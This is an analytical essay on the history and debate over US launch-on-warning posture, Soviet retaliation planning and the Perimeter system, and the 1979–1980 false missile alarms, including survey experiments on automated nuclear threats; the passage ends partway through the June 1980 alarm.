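# Launch on warning and launch under attack: the posture debate and false alarms

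## Why the United States can launch its missiles before an attack lands

Launch on warning means firing nuclear missiles because sensors report an incoming attack, before any warhead has exploded. American war plans have included this option since 1979, mainly because the country's intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) sit in concrete silos at fixed, well-known locations. An ICBM takes about 30 minutes to fly between Russia and the United States, so a president could in principle launch all the American ICBMs while the attacking missiles were still in the air.

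The United States also has ballistic missiles on submarines (SLBMs) and nuclear weapons for bombers. Submarines at sea are hard to find. Bombers are slow, but unlike ballistic missiles, they can turn back. Adam Lowther, a deterrence analyst, and Derek Williams, an Air Force officer, count 400 ICBMs in 450 silos in War on the Rocks' *Why America Has a Launch on Attack Option* (2023). Each missile carries one warhead. Submarine missiles carry about 1,000 more warheads and bombers could deliver hundreds, according to Natalie Montoya and R. Scott Kemp, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, in War on the Rocks' *Launch Under Attack* (2023).

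Warning comes from infrared satellites, which detect the launch, and from ground radars, which track the missiles later in flight. The rule of dual phenomenology requires both kinds of sensor to indicate an attack, because they work on different physical principles and should not fail in the same way. Montoya and Kemp point out that neither can show whether the incoming missiles carry armed nuclear warheads.

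A president who receives such a report can launch before the warheads land, or ride out the whole attack and retaliate with whatever survives. The official American name for the first choice is launch under attack. The Joint Chiefs of Staff defined it as carrying out the war plan after warning and "prior to first impact", so it means launch on warning, even though the name suggests a country already being hit. The definition appears in a collection of declassified records from the National Security Archive (2019), a nongovernmental research group, and much of the history below draws on the same collection.

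Writers still distinguish launch on warning from launch under attack, partly because the military once did so in practice. Bruce Blair, a former launch officer who became a critic of the option, told the National Security Archive that presidents had authorized some commanders in advance to fire. Those commanders had to wait for confirmation of an attack, though not for evidence of massive destruction. The Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the bombers and ICBMs, called this delayed reaction launch under attack. The distinction also has a diplomatic use. Lowther and Williams quote a fact sheet in which the State Department says the United States has no launch-on-warning doctrine. They accept that the two terms are interchangeable, but argue that the denial is consistent with the facts because a country can have the option to launch on warning without adopting it as doctrine.

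### Silos and minutes

Arithmetic shows why planners worried about the silos. Suppose an attacker aims two warheads at each of 400 silos, and each warhead independently has a probability *p* of destroying its target. A silo survives only if both warheads fail, so the expected number of surviving silos is 400(1 − *p*)², which is 100 if *p* is 0.5 and 16 if *p* is 0.8.

The attack uses 800 warheads in either case, but it could use fewer missiles. If each attacking missile carried ten independently aimed warheads, 80 missiles would be enough, and at *p* = 0.8 those 80 would destroy 384. This is why American officials around 1970 feared that the Soviet Union would put accurate multiple warheads on its large SS-9 missile. If the United States launched its Minuteman ICBMs on warning, *p* would no longer matter. Analysts at the contractor McDonnell Douglas observed, in a study published by the National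 Security Archive, that Soviet accuracy would be "unimportant because the Minuteman silos will be empty".

The United States can launch its missiles before an attack lands only if several steps fit into the attacking missiles' flight time. First, satellites detect the launch, which gives nearly 30 minutes of warning for an ICBM attack, compared with about 15 in the 1960s, when the United States had only radars. Officers then assess the report and pass it up through a series of emergency conferences to the president, who decides whether to launch. The order goes out in code, and the launch crews receive, decode and authenticate it, then turn their keys. The missiles must then climb clear of their bases before the first warheads arrive.

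Estimates of how long the last steps take have varied widely. The McDonnell Douglas analysts allowed four minutes to transmit and decode the order and eleven more for the crews, because Air Force procedure held every crew back until all had finished their preparations. That would leave about 15 minutes for everything before the order. Blair, who served in the early 1970s, thought the eleven-minute figure was out of date and said the crews needed three minutes at most. In 1975 analysts at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that works for the Air Force, estimated seven minutes from the president's decision to missiles at high altitude. That would leave about 23 minutes for detection, assessment and decision. Montoya and Kemp give the president at most 20 minutes against land-based missiles, and possibly none against missiles from a submarine close to the American coast.

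### How the option entered the war plan

American officials considered launching missiles on warning of an attack before they had the missiles to do it. In June 1959 Jerome Wiesner, a science adviser, told President Eisenhower that infrared sensors could give enough time to fire missiles "before they are destroyed". But a study for the National Security Council from the same period questioned whether the United States would ever launch "irrecallable" missiles based on a warning system alone.

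Robert McNamara, defense secretary under Kennedy and Johnson, seems to have opposed launch on warning, though the evidence is second-hand. A witness recalled a meeting at which General Bernard Schriever cited launch on warning as a reason to build an early-warning satellite. McNamara replied furiously that the United States would never do it while he and Kennedy held office, even if that meant buying 10,000 Minuteman missiles. The story fits his refusal in August 1962 to deploy the satellite, partly because he thought hardened silos made early warning less important. But he did think a launch on warning was possible. In 1961 he had assured a senator that 15 minutes was enough to assess a warning, consult the president and launch the alert bombers and many of the ICBMs.

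In 1968 SAC planners considered a "pindown" attack, in which Soviet submarine missiles would explode above the Minuteman fields to keep the Minutemen from launching. They judged "fire on warning" the best military answer but "politically unacceptable". The technical objection, that warnings could be false, weakened soon afterwards. Laurence Lynn, an analyst on Nixon's staff, reported in 1969 that half of the initial reports from one type of radar were false, but that a new satellite might produce only one false alarm a year. Harold Brown, a former Air Force secretary then on the American arms control delegation, wrote in 1970 that the country could fairly easily have a launch-on-warning capability by the mid-1970s, but he did not recommend it as doctrine.

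Missile crews practiced launch on warning before it was official policy. Blair recalled rehearsing it a hundred times as a crew member between 1972 and 1974, when the satellites were coming into service. The Pentagon avoided drawing attention to the subject. When the Air Force planned to fire a test missile in response to a satellite warning, Deputy Defense Secretary Robert Ellsworth cancelled the demonstration.

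Under President Carter, a review of nuclear targeting recommended a launch-under-attack option that used only ICBMs. Brown, by then defense secretary, endorsed it as "an interim measure designed to strengthen deterrence" while the government looked for better ways to protect the missiles. On 1 October 1979, planners formally added a Minuteman-only option to SIOP-5D, then the current edition of the Single Integrated Operational Plan, the American plan for nuclear war. They added bombers and submarine missiles to the option during the 1980s, after SAC persuaded Brown that ICBMs alone could not achieve the plan's aims.

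President Reagan's directive NSDD-13, of October 1981, influenced later policy. It ruled out relying on launch on warning in an "irrevocable manner" but required leaving Soviet planners with "strong uncertainty" about the American response. Bombers, which can turn back, were to take off on warning.

### Current policy

Later presidents kept the option while distancing themselves from it. As a candidate, George W. Bush warned that keeping so many weapons on high alert might create unacceptable risks, and Barack Obama called for a smaller role for launch under attack. Neither changed the posture of the ICBMs. In its 2018 Nuclear Posture Review, the Trump administration promised to "retain the option of launching those forces promptly". McDonnell (2018) criticised this passage in *Prove It*, for reasons discussed below.

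The fullest recent official text is the Department of Defense's *Report on the Nuclear Employment Strategy of the United States* (2024), a public summary of classified guidance from President Biden. ICBMs stay on day-to-day alert. The United States keeps the ability to launch during a nuclear attack but "does not depend on a launch-under-attack policy" for a credible response, wording that closely follows Biden's 2022 posture review. Under the guidance, the department must keep reducing any pressure to launch during an attack. Only the president can order nuclear use, and Mount and Kristensen (2024), in *Biden Nuclear Weapons Employment Guidance Leaves Nuclear Decisions to Trump*, found no change in the procedure for authorising a launch.

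The second Trump administration chose a less formal "nuclear strategy review" over a new posture review. The review was still under way in September 2026, according to the Arms Control Association's *DOD Officials Preview U.S. Tactical Weapons Push* (2026), and the officials in charge had confirmed that there would be no change to declaratory policy, meaning what the government says publicly about when it would use nuclear weapons. *New Pentagon Strategy Embraces Potential Use of "Tactical" Nuclear Weapons* (Wilkins, 2026) reported that two senators were urging the defense secretary in late November to drop the plans. Public discussion of the review has centred on shorter-range weapons for regional wars, and the 2024 wording on launch under attack appears to be the latest published.

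The review could still affect how quickly other countries would launch. Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon official who leads it, reportedly wants less emphasis on "damage limitation", the requirement to destroy as many enemy nuclear weapons as possible before they can be used. The Arms Control Association's *Anticipating the Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2026) argues that this requirement gives Russia and China a reason to fire early in a crisis. That reason is the fear of losing their silos, which also led the United States to develop its option to launch before an attack lands.

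### Whether the option deters

The case for the option is that a first strike against silos makes sense only if the missiles are still inside when the warheads arrive. Brown argued in 1970 that the prospect of a launch on "unambiguous" warning would make such an attack "a relatively risky and unattractive" proposition. The physicist Richard Garwin also defended the option as a way to strengthen deterrence. On this view, the president need not have decided to launch early, because an attacker who cannot rule it out has to plan for it. At a meeting in December 1975, Ford's advisers agreed to keep Moscow uncertain, and Brent Scowcroft, the national security adviser, remarked that it was no disadvantage "if we appear irrational to the Soviets".

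In a 1975 RAND study, Carl Builder and his colleagues wanted the United States to develop the technical ability to launch its ICBMs under attack, so that no adversary would dare assume it could destroy them on the ground. But they also wanted better evidence than a satellite warning before any launch, and raised the possibility of waiting for confirmed explosions on American soil. They advised against announcing the policy, and did not think the survival of the ICBMs was important enough to justify a commitment to launch.

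That position is hard to hold in practice. Uncertainty deters only if the United States can actually launch quickly, and that ability makes it possible to launch on a false alarm. Paul Nitze, a veteran official who took a hard line on the Soviet Union, called launch on warning "inexcusably dangerous" in a "time of intense crisis". An attack is most plausible during a crisis, so a mistaken warning is easiest to believe then. Even so, Nitze admitted that the vulnerability of Minuteman might force the United States into launch on warning.

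The Pentagon's 1978 study accepted that a credible ability to launch before an attack landed might well help deter the Soviets by creating "great uncertainty" in their minds, but it rejected the option as a way to keep the ICBM force effective. Using it would require the president and every possible successor to know the warning systems thoroughly and decide almost at once. It would also require a way to transfer authority within minutes if the president could not be reached. The study said a president could decide in that time but "shouldn't, as a matter of policy, have to do so".

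William Odom, a lieutenant colonel on Carter's White House staff, criticized the option in a memo in the autumn of 1979, when it had just entered the war plan. He objected first that American sensors were "just not good enough" to establish that an attack on the ICBMs had begun. A false alarm at NORAD, the North American air defence command, gave this objection some support a few weeks later, although other sensors helped to expose the mistake. Odom also questioned the choice of targets. The option aimed the missiles at "empty Soviet silos" and some conventional military targets, so the United States would save its ICBMs from destruction only to waste many of them. Finally, he argued that explosions from this first salvo could destroy American warheads arriving minutes later in a larger strike, an effect known as fratricide.

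Odom wanted the option cancelled, but his memo probably went no further than his superior, Zbigniew Brzezinski. His objection about targets was the easiest to meet, because the targeting review had already proposed a broader set, including command posts, though many of those stood near cities.

A Pentagon report in mid-1981 examined whether the option would work against an attack that opened with submarine missiles aimed at American command and communications. The attack would reach those systems 3.5 minutes after the first missile broke the surface of the sea, and no combination of equipment and procedure could assess the warning, get a decision and send the order in that time. The report rated the chance of an assured launch "extremely low". The finding describes the system of 1981, and Reagan's government then spent heavily on better communications, but such upgrades cannot lengthen the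 flight time of a missile fired from close offshore.

### The exchange of 2023

Montoya and Kemp reexamined the assumption behind the whole debate, that the silos would not survive. They simulated Russian attacks with one, two and three warheads per silo, and a fourth attack in which Russia fired all its deployed ballistic missiles, running each simulation 10,000 times. They assumed that no Russian missile failed and no Russian warhead interfered with another, which exaggerates the damage. About 205 American missiles survived in their silos after the smallest attack, and about 102 after the largest.

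More silos survive in these results than the simple formula would predict. If one warhead per silo leaves 205 of 400, then *p* is about 0.49, and an all-out attack with three or four equally effective and independent warheads per silo would leave only about 42. In the simulation, the later warheads must therefore add less than the first ones do. The conclusion depends on details such as the accuracy of Russia's remaining weapons, and fewer silos would survive if that accuracy improved.

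They then asked whether 102 missiles would be enough. By their count, Russia has 138 nuclear targets: 126 silos and twelve bases. Assigning two warheads to each silo and four to each base takes 300 of the 400 American missiles and leaves 100 for everything else. After an all-out Russian attack, they argue, the 300 are no longer needed because the weapons they were meant to destroy have already been launched, and the 102 surviving missiles can replace the other 100. This is slightly off, since twelve of the 300 were for bomber bases, which a missile attack would not empty. But the calculation also leaves out the submarines, and a shortfall of a few warheads hardly matters compared with those.

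Lowther and Williams concede that the ICBM force is very hard to destroy. They defend the option to launch before an attack lands because it leaves President Putin unable to know whether he would be striking empty silos. They argue that if the United States took the force off alert, Russia could attack in waves, using satellites to see which silos had survived and then firing at those again. When the missiles are ready to launch, Russia has to commit far more warheads to its first strike.

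This is a good argument against missiles that need hours to prepare. It is weaker against Montoya and Kemp's proposal to wait until sensors confirm a nuclear explosion, because a force that waits that long can still fire between the first and second waves. Lowther and Williams treat the two as the same because they believe only de-alerting, a physical or procedural change that slows a launch, would prove that the United States had given up the option.

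They also argue that conventional cruise missiles could destroy submarines in port and bombers on the ground before the nuclear attack began, which would leave the United States more dependent on its ICBMs. They add that Russia might build beyond the limits of the New START treaty, which expired in February 2026. On the risk of accidents, they reply that in every known error, another layer of safeguards worked. Montoya and Kemp are less reassured, because one faulty input can pass through several layers if they all draw on the same data.

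### How sure a president would have to be

A president deciding whether to launch could weigh the expected benefit against the expected harm. Let *q* be the probability that a reported attack is real, *B* the value of the missiles that an early launch would save, and *C* the harm from a nuclear war begun by mistake. Launching gains *B* if the attack is real and loses *C* if it is not, so it beats waiting only when *qB* > (1 − *q*)*C*, or equivalently, when *q* > *C*/(*B* + *C*). If a mistaken war is 100 times as bad as losing the missiles, the president must be about 99 percent sure that the attack is real, and if it is 1,000 times as bad, about 99.9 percent sure.

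Much of the argument over the option is about the size of *B*. It is smaller if 100 or 200 missiles would survive anyway, or if the missiles saved would only hit empty silos. It is larger if the submarines and bombers are already gone. Deterrence does not affect *B*, because by the time a president has to decide, either deterrence has failed or the alarm is false.

The probability *q* depends on how rare real attacks are as well as on how reliable the sensors are. Suppose that the chance of a real attack is one in 1,000 each year and that the sensors would never miss it. For a warning to be 99 percent likely to be genuine, false alarms convincing enough to reach the president would have to occur less than about once in 100,000 years. A satellite that gives one false alarm a year cannot come close to that standard by itself. Two independent systems might come near it, and the McDonnell Douglas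 analysts called the chance of both failing together "infinitesimal", but they were assuming that the two systems' errors had nothing in common.

A crisis would make a real attack more likely, so the case for having the option to launch before an attack lands is strongest then, but that is also when Nitze feared the option most. The case is weaker for a surprise attack without a preceding crisis. McDonnell criticized the 2018 posture review for asserting the danger of such an attack without weighing it against the danger of a mistaken launch. Colby said in August 2026 that he feared an escalating regional war more than a "mass attack" on the United States, as Breaking Defense (2026) reported from a recording of his remarks.

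## How the Soviet Union planned to retaliate, and the Perimeter system

Soviet leaders worried about their silos, as American presidents did, but had less time to act. Their planners distinguished three kinds of retaliation. A *vstrechnyy* ("meeting") strike is launch on warning. An *otvetno-vstrechnyy* strike, or launch from under attack, is launched after the first warheads have exploded on Soviet territory and while the rest are still on their way. An *otvetnyy* ("answering") strike comes after riding out the whole attack.

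These definitions come from Gennady Khromov, who worked with the Soviet government's Military-Industrial Commission from the 1960s. He wrote them by hand in a copy of *Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces*, a reference book edited by the researcher Pavel Podvig, who later published them on his website, the Russian Nuclear Forces Project. Khromov was correcting much of the literature, which uses *otvetno-vstrechnyy* to mean launch on warning. By his account, the Soviet Union never relied on launch on warning and could order an *otvetno-vstrechnyy* strike only after the first nuclear explosions on its territory.

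### The choice of ride-out

At the end of the 1960s the Soviet Union had about 1,000 light ICBMs and 200 heavy ones, mostly in silos too weak to survive an attack, so the force was useful mainly for striking first. The argument over what should replace it was so bitter that it became known as the "small civil war". The Russian Nuclear Forces Project's *In defense of silo-based MIRVed ICBMs* (2021) identifies Andrei Grechko, the defence minister, and Yuri Mozzhorin, who headed a leading missile research institute, as opponents in the dispute. Grechko wanted to keep large numbers of cheap missiles and the option of a pre-emptive strike. Mozzhorin, supported by Dmitry Ustinov, a Central Committee secretary, argued for hardened silos and retaliation. A commission under the scientist Mstislav Keldysh studied the question for more than a year and recommended riding out an attack before retaliating.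 The Defence Council confirmed the choice in July 1969.

It is less clear how seriously anyone considered launch on warning at the time. Podvig wrote in 2021 that it did not come up, but in 2025 that the leadership considered and rejected it. Soviet witnesses recalled that Prime Minister Alexei Kosygin "very categorically" forbade officials even to discuss it (Burr and Savranskaya, 2009, *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure*).

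The decision also explains why Soviet missiles carried multiple warheads, which alarmed Washington. If only a handful of missiles would survive an attack, each should carry as many warheads as possible for retaliation. American officials thought the warheads were meant to destroy the Minuteman silos. *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (Podvig, 2008) presents evidence against this from Soviet flight-test records. Half the warheads from the missiles introduced in 1979 fell within about 400 metres of the target, whereas American intelligence assumed 220 to 280 metres.

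The difference matters a great deal against a silo. If *CEP* is the radius within which half the warheads fall, and *R* is the distance at which an explosion destroys the silo, one warhead destroys it with probability 1 − 0.5^(*R*²/*CEP*²). A formula in *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, a chapter of the book that Khromov annotated, gives an *R* of about 320 metres for a half-megaton warhead and a hardened silo. Two warheads per silo would therefore destroy 89 percent of the silos if *CEP* were 250 metres, but only 58 percent if it were 400. Podvig estimates that in 1991 the Soviet force had barely reached the capability that American intelligence had credited it with ten years earlier. The fear that helped put launch under attack into the American war plan in 1979 therefore arose well before the Soviet force posed that threat.

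Geography also made launch on warning harder for the Soviet Union. The United States had radars far forward, in Greenland and Britain, while Soviet radars stood on the edge of Soviet territory and would detect incoming missiles late. Satellites could detect a launch sooner, but a leader who wanted both kinds of sensor to agree would still have to wait for the radars, so satellites could make a warning more reliable without leaving more time to decide. Ryabikhin (2019), in *Russia's NC3 and Early Warning Systems*, puts the satellites' lead over the radars at only about a minute. That seems too low for missiles from North America, which fly for many minutes before Russian radars can detect them, but a longer lead would help only a leader willing to act on satellite data alone.

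### From alarm to launch order

Riding out an attack before retaliating required a command system that would still work afterwards. Podvig (*Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, 2025) reconstructs the Soviet system from interviews, memoirs and a book by Valery Yarynich, who had worked on Soviet nuclear command systems. The designers wanted an unauthorised launch to be about as unlikely as a catastrophic collision with a large asteroid. In peacetime the system is physically unable to carry out a launch order.

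The warning system first raises an alarm and grades it by size, from a single target to a massive launch. Officers at the air defence and General Staff command centres assess the alarm, although the most serious ones may go up the chain of command automatically. The General Staff's duty officer then connects the country's leaders in a conference call. The call probably has to include the General Secretary (now the president), the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff. Each has a portable terminal called a Cheget, and Ryabikhin reports that permission to use nuclear weapons requires codes from at least two of the three.

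If the leaders agree to act, they send the preliminary command. This opens the channels that carry a launch order but doesn't launch any missiles, so the leaders can send it on evidence too weak to justify a launch. The General Staff then waits for sensors to detect nuclear explosions on the country's territory. The leaders would give the launch order only after that, and they could still decide against it. They might have judged a single missile, or even a single explosion, to be a probable accident and not retaliated. For this reason, Podvig considers the false alarms of 1983 and 1995 less dangerous than their reputation suggests.

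According to the 2001 chapter, another safeguard was that the system would not accept a launch order without a "missile attack" signal from the early-warning network. To strike first, the supreme commander and the defence minister would together have had to order staff at the central command post to generate the signal by hand, whereas an American president can order a first strike without anyone's agreement.

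### Firing during the attack

By the early 1980s American missiles were becoming accurate enough to threaten hardened silos, and relying only on riding out an attack looked less secure. The Soviet Union began preparing to fire during an attack as well as after it. An attacker cannot hit every silo at once, so many silos would have a few minutes between the first explosions elsewhere and the arrival of the warheads aimed at them. To be able to launch in those minutes, the Rocket Forces kept the gyroscopes of their newer silo missiles spinning. Engineers also hardened the missiles so that they could take off just after neighbouring silos had been hit. The R-36M2, which entered service in 1988, had a black coating that apparently helped it fly through a mushroom cloud. Khromov said that the programme, and especially the electronics, cost as much as the hardened silos of the early 1970s.

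The Soviet Union still relied on mobile missiles to retaliate after riding out an attack. In *A note on mobile missiles in the Kataev archive*, Podvig (2021) translates a Soviet staff note from about 1990 that lists 267 mobile launchers, 24 on trains and the rest on trucks. The military expected about 15 percent of such launchers to survive an attack and to destroy 80 targets in the United States. That is only about 40 launchers, but each rail missile carried ten warheads. If 15 percent of each type survived, they would carry about 72 warheads, close to the number of targets.

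The note gives silo missiles the main role in a launch from under attack and does not mention launch on warning. It also sets a goal of hitting 200 targets. Podvig calls that number arbitrary because he doubts that the ability to hit 200 targets would deter anyone who was not already deterred by the ability to hit 80.

### Perimeter

All these plans could fail if the first warheads killed the leaders and destroyed the General Staff's command post. Perimeter, often called the Dead Hand, was the backup for that case. Its command rockets appear in Soviet force tables from 1984. The head of the Rocket Forces confirmed in 2011 that the system was still on duty, and the Russian Nuclear Forces Project reported new command missiles at Yur'ya in August 2022.

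The leaders activate the backup in advance through the preliminary command. This authorises a reserve command post to order a launch if sensors have recorded nuclear explosions on national territory and the post has established that both the leadership and the General Staff's central command post are lost. The post can then fire the command rockets, whose radio transmitters broadcast the launch order and the authorisation codes over the missile fields for 20 to 50 minutes. A silo missile that receives the signal can launch without any action by its crew.

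American intelligence watched a test on 13 November 1984 in which two Soviet missiles took off 40 minutes apart. Bruce Blair, the former launch officer, reconstructed the test from interviews with American officials and with Russians who had designed and operated the system. According to *Russia's Doomsday Weapons* (Blair, 1993), the General Staff sent an activating message from a simulated war room in Leningrad to a radio station near Moscow. The station transmitted a launch order to a command rocket at the Kapustin Yar test site. The rocket flew within radio range of Kazakhstan and relayed the order to an SS-18 missile, which launched from its silo towards Kamchatka.

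### How automatic it was

Blair called the system a "doomsday machine". He wrote that a small team had to carry out some mechanical procedures and that the rest was "totally automated", with the equipment detecting the explosions and the break in communications, composing the launch order and sending it. Yarynich, who had worked on Perimeter, described it as having human operators. According to the 2001 chapter, an early plan would have fired the command rockets automatically unless someone halted the process within a set time. The Soviet authorities dropped the plan because they feared nobody would be able to halt the process.

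Former Soviet officials interviewed by a Pentagon contractor also disagreed about whether the military had an automatic trigger. General Andrian Danilevich said the military had found automatic triggers too dangerous and unreliable and had stopped developing them. Several others said an automatic trigger was in place, for use only in a crisis.

A 1985 document by Oleg Belyakov, who ran the Central Committee's military industry department, is better evidence than these recollections. In it, he complained that a proposal for a "fully automated retaliatory strike system" had received too little attention, according to the Russian Nuclear Forces Project. He wrote this after the 1984 test, so the system tested cannot have been the one he wanted. Podvig (2025) adds that Soviet documents show the idea had too little support among the leadership, and that the command system never operated in a fully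 automated mode. It is still unknown how much freedom the officers at the reserve post would have had. Ryabikhin mentions unconfirmed reports that artificial intelligence software now runs Perimeter, but the system's current capabilities are secret.

Some of the disagreement comes from confusing two kinds of automation. Blair was right that a missile could launch from its silo without its crew, but the evidence suggests that a human, not a machine, had to decide to fire the command rockets.

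### Whether the backup makes waiting safer

Podvig argues that leaders with such a system do not have to decide within minutes, because killing them would not prevent retaliation and their plans already assume that most of the land-based missiles will be lost. Waiting for confirmed explosions makes it almost certain that the attack is real before anyone takes an irreversible step. An early launch would save more missiles, but those missiles matter less if the few that survive an attack are enough to retaliate.

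This depends on enough missiles surviving. The Russian Nuclear Forces Project concedes that no one can know the number in advance and that it could be zero. Leaders who came to doubt that enough would survive would again have a reason to launch early.

Leaders can send the preliminary command on doubtful evidence, and according to the 2001 chapter, they could send it in a crisis before any alarm. One nuclear explosion in Moscow, whether from an accident, a terrorist bomb or a stray missile, could then meet the remaining conditions together by setting off the sensors and cutting off the leaders and the General Staff. The officers at the reserve post would have to judge whether a war had begun, with nobody to ask, whereas a fully automatic system would launch. Human operators reduce this danger but do not remove it, and Blair's warning that the risk "clearly increases in a nuclear crisis" applies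 to them as well.

### The dispute over launch on warning

Blair believed that launch on warning had become central to Soviet and later Russian posture, and for years this was close to the standard view. The 2001 chapter drew heavily on Blair's 1995 book and named launch on warning as a main Soviet option. In its account, the leaders could order a launch once the warning system reported an attack. Explosions were a condition only if a command post had to act without the leaders. Podvig (2006), in *Reducing the Risk of an Accidental Launch*, still assumed that both countries kept the option. The contractor's interviews also support Blair's view, since Burr and Savranskaya report from them that Soviet defence leaders came to put more emphasis on launch on warning after Kosygin's ban.

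Podvig now rejects this view, mainly because of Khromov's notes and the staff note on mobile missiles. This evidence is thin, consisting of one well-placed official's testimony and a paper on a narrower subject. But Podvig's interpretation can explain much of the evidence on the other side. If an official spoke of an *otvetno-vstrechnyy* strike, an English account could easily report it as launch on warning. Early-warning radars and high-readiness missiles are useful for firing during an attack as well as before it.

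Podvig accepts that the Soviet system was technically able to launch on warning. The dispute is therefore about what the leaders intended to do after sending the preliminary command, and a later leader could change those intentions without rebuilding the system.

Russian statements since 2018 have moved closer to Blair's account. That year President Putin described a retaliation that looked like launch on warning and said the attackers would "simply perish". Russia's 2020 doctrine allowed nuclear use if it received "reliable data on the launch of ballistic missiles" attacking Russia or its allies. A 2024 revision added a massive launch of other air and space weapons, including aircraft and cruise missiles, and does not require the attack to be nuclear.

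These texts set out when Russia may use nuclear weapons, but not when it would. Podvig suggests that the wording may be meant to make an attacker less certain, which is also why President Ford's advisers favored American silence in 1975. The geography that limited Soviet radars has not changed, and he sees no reason why the basic procedure should have. Still, Russia has invested heavily in its warning system. It can launch before any explosion if its leaders choose to, and no public evidence shows whether they would wait for one.

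### Automation as a threat

Belyakov wanted the Soviet Union to tell its adversary when the automatic system was on, presumably to discourage an attack on the leadership. Two Americans, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, have argued that the United States needs a dead hand of its own. Lowther also defends the option to launch before an attack lands. In *Out of the Loop*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) tested how people respond when a state uses automation more aggressively, to protect a conquest.

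In a September 2023 study, 800 British adults were asked to imagine a Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030. Everyone first read a vague warning from Putin that NATO should not use missiles or strike aircraft against the invaders. About half then read an explicit nuclear threat that left the final decision to Putin. The others read that an artificial intelligence system would launch a nuclear weapon automatically if it detected NATO missiles or aircraft.

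Automation made the threat more believable. It added about 12 percentage points to the perceived probability of nuclear use if NATO crossed the line, and the share strongly opposed to crossing it rose from 10.9 to 20 percent. It also added over 13 points to the perceived risk that Russia would use nuclear weapons by mistake when NATO had done nothing to trigger their use.

A second experiment, with about 1,060 people in February 2024, left out the statement that a computer would make the final decision. Most of the results held, but the effect on willingness to back down was no longer statistically significant. In October 2024, 117 members of the British parliament read both versions of the threat. Automation did not significantly change their average estimate of the chance of nuclear use (39.1 percent with automation, 38.5 percent without) or of mistaken use (28.2 and 26.3 percent). But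 they were about 9 percentage points less likely to support crossing the line when the threat was automated.

In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) describe automated threats as "more credible", a summary that fits their results from the public samples better than those from members of parliament. They also note that Perimeter was defensive and passed authority to a lower-level official. Their experiments instead involve a publicly announced machine that has no such official and is used to keep NATO out of a regional war, so they offer little evidence on whether a dead hand would deter a nuclear attack.

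## The false alarms of 1979, 1983 and 1995

Officers in the American warning system sorted out false signs of attack almost daily. After several serious alarms, Senators Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater investigated the system for the Senate Armed Services Committee. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980) describes three levels of emergency conference. In the first, a missile display conference, duty officers at the main command posts compared their data. In 1979 they held 1,544 routine conferences of this kind and another 78 to examine possible threats to North America. If the commander of NORAD, the air defense command, thought a threat was possible, a threat assessment conference brought in more senior people, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs. The third level, a missile attack conference, would bring in the president, but nobody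 had ever convened one when the senators reported in October 1980.

Officers held four threat assessment conferences in 1979 and 1980. For the first, at four in the morning on 3 October 1979, the Pentagon's command center telephoned William Odom, the White House critic of launch under attack. *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (1979), which Odom wrote that day, records that a West Coast radar had indicated "with high confidence" that a submarine missile would land 150 nautical miles off Oregon. The radar had picked up a rocket body falling out of orbit. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) reports that Odom told Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, that the experience was "chilling" and made him wonder how to use the four or five minutes left.

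### The test data of November 1979

On 9 November 1979 warning displays at NORAD, SAC headquarters and the Pentagon showed a massive Soviet missile attack. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) attributed the false alarm to software that was simulating an attack in a test of NORAD's computers, and whose output somehow crossed into the live display. This corrected newspaper reports that someone had loaded a training tape by mistake. NORAD had asked for a separate computer for such tests but did not get the money. After a four-month investigation, NORAD's commander, James Hartinger (1980), reported that his staff could not reproduce the failure. He left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it.

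Popular accounts disagree about the number of missiles in the 1979 false alarm. In a secret memo to Carter, which Odom forwarded under the title *NORAD False Alarm* (1979), Defense Secretary Harold Brown mentioned "over 200" submarine missiles. Records that the National Security Archive released in 2020 put the total at 1,400 ballistic missiles. Both figures can be right if the rest were ICBMs, because Brown mentioned the submarine missiles only to point out that the radars had detected none.

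Brown wrote that officers at SAC and the Pentagon noticed anomalies within a minute. The satellites and radars were working normally but detected no launches. A threat assessment conference dismissed the attack less than six minutes after the first alarm. According to the Archive's summary of the 2020 release, however, NORAD concluded after eight minutes that an "attack was underway". That is hard to believe, since NORAD officers told Hart that they had thought the warning very probably false almost from the start. If the summary accidentally omitted "no" before "attack", the two accounts differ by only a few minutes.

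Ten fighters took off to defend against bombers. The national airborne command post, an aircraft from which the president could direct a nuclear war, also took off, but without the president. Brown told Carter in a memo that no nuclear-armed aircraft had been activated and that nobody had raised the alert level of any nuclear force. Daryl Kimball (2019) wrote for the Arms Control Association that bomber and missile forces "went on full alert", which contradicts the memo.

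Brown had reason to reassure the president, and not everyone in the White House trusted his explanation. Brzezinski's deputy, David Aaron, called it an "unbelievable fuzzy-ball", according to *National Security Policy*, a volume of records published by the State Department. Carter wrote on the memo that the mistake "should have been reported to me immediately".

The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, complained to Carter that the alarm was "fraught with a tremendous danger". Odom, in *Brezhnev Message on the NORAD Alert*, dismissed the complaint as the start of a propaganda campaign. But Marshall Shulman, who advised the secretary of state on Soviet policy, wrote in a State Department (1979) memo that such alerts were not rare and that the "complacency" about them disturbed him.

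### June 1980 and the 3 a.m. phone call

At about 2:26 a.m. Washington time on 3 June 1980, SAC's display showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States, and then 200. Within two minutes SAC ordered bomber crews to board their aircraft and start the engines. The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), Brown's next memo to Carter, reports that SAC's display showed 2,020 missiles after six minutes and that the Pentagon's showed 200 after twelve. Shortly afterwards, the Pentagon's display showed 220 ICBMs that had supposedly already landed. The national airborne command post taxied into position but stayed on the ground, according to a fact sheet that Brzezinski (1980) circulated, while its counterpart in the Pacific took off.

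NORAD's own screens showed no attack because the fault was in a minicomputer that sent NORAD's data to the other command posts. The duty officers suspected an error from the start, since the sensors had detected nothing and each post was receiving different numbers. They ended the threat assessment conference after 32 minutes.

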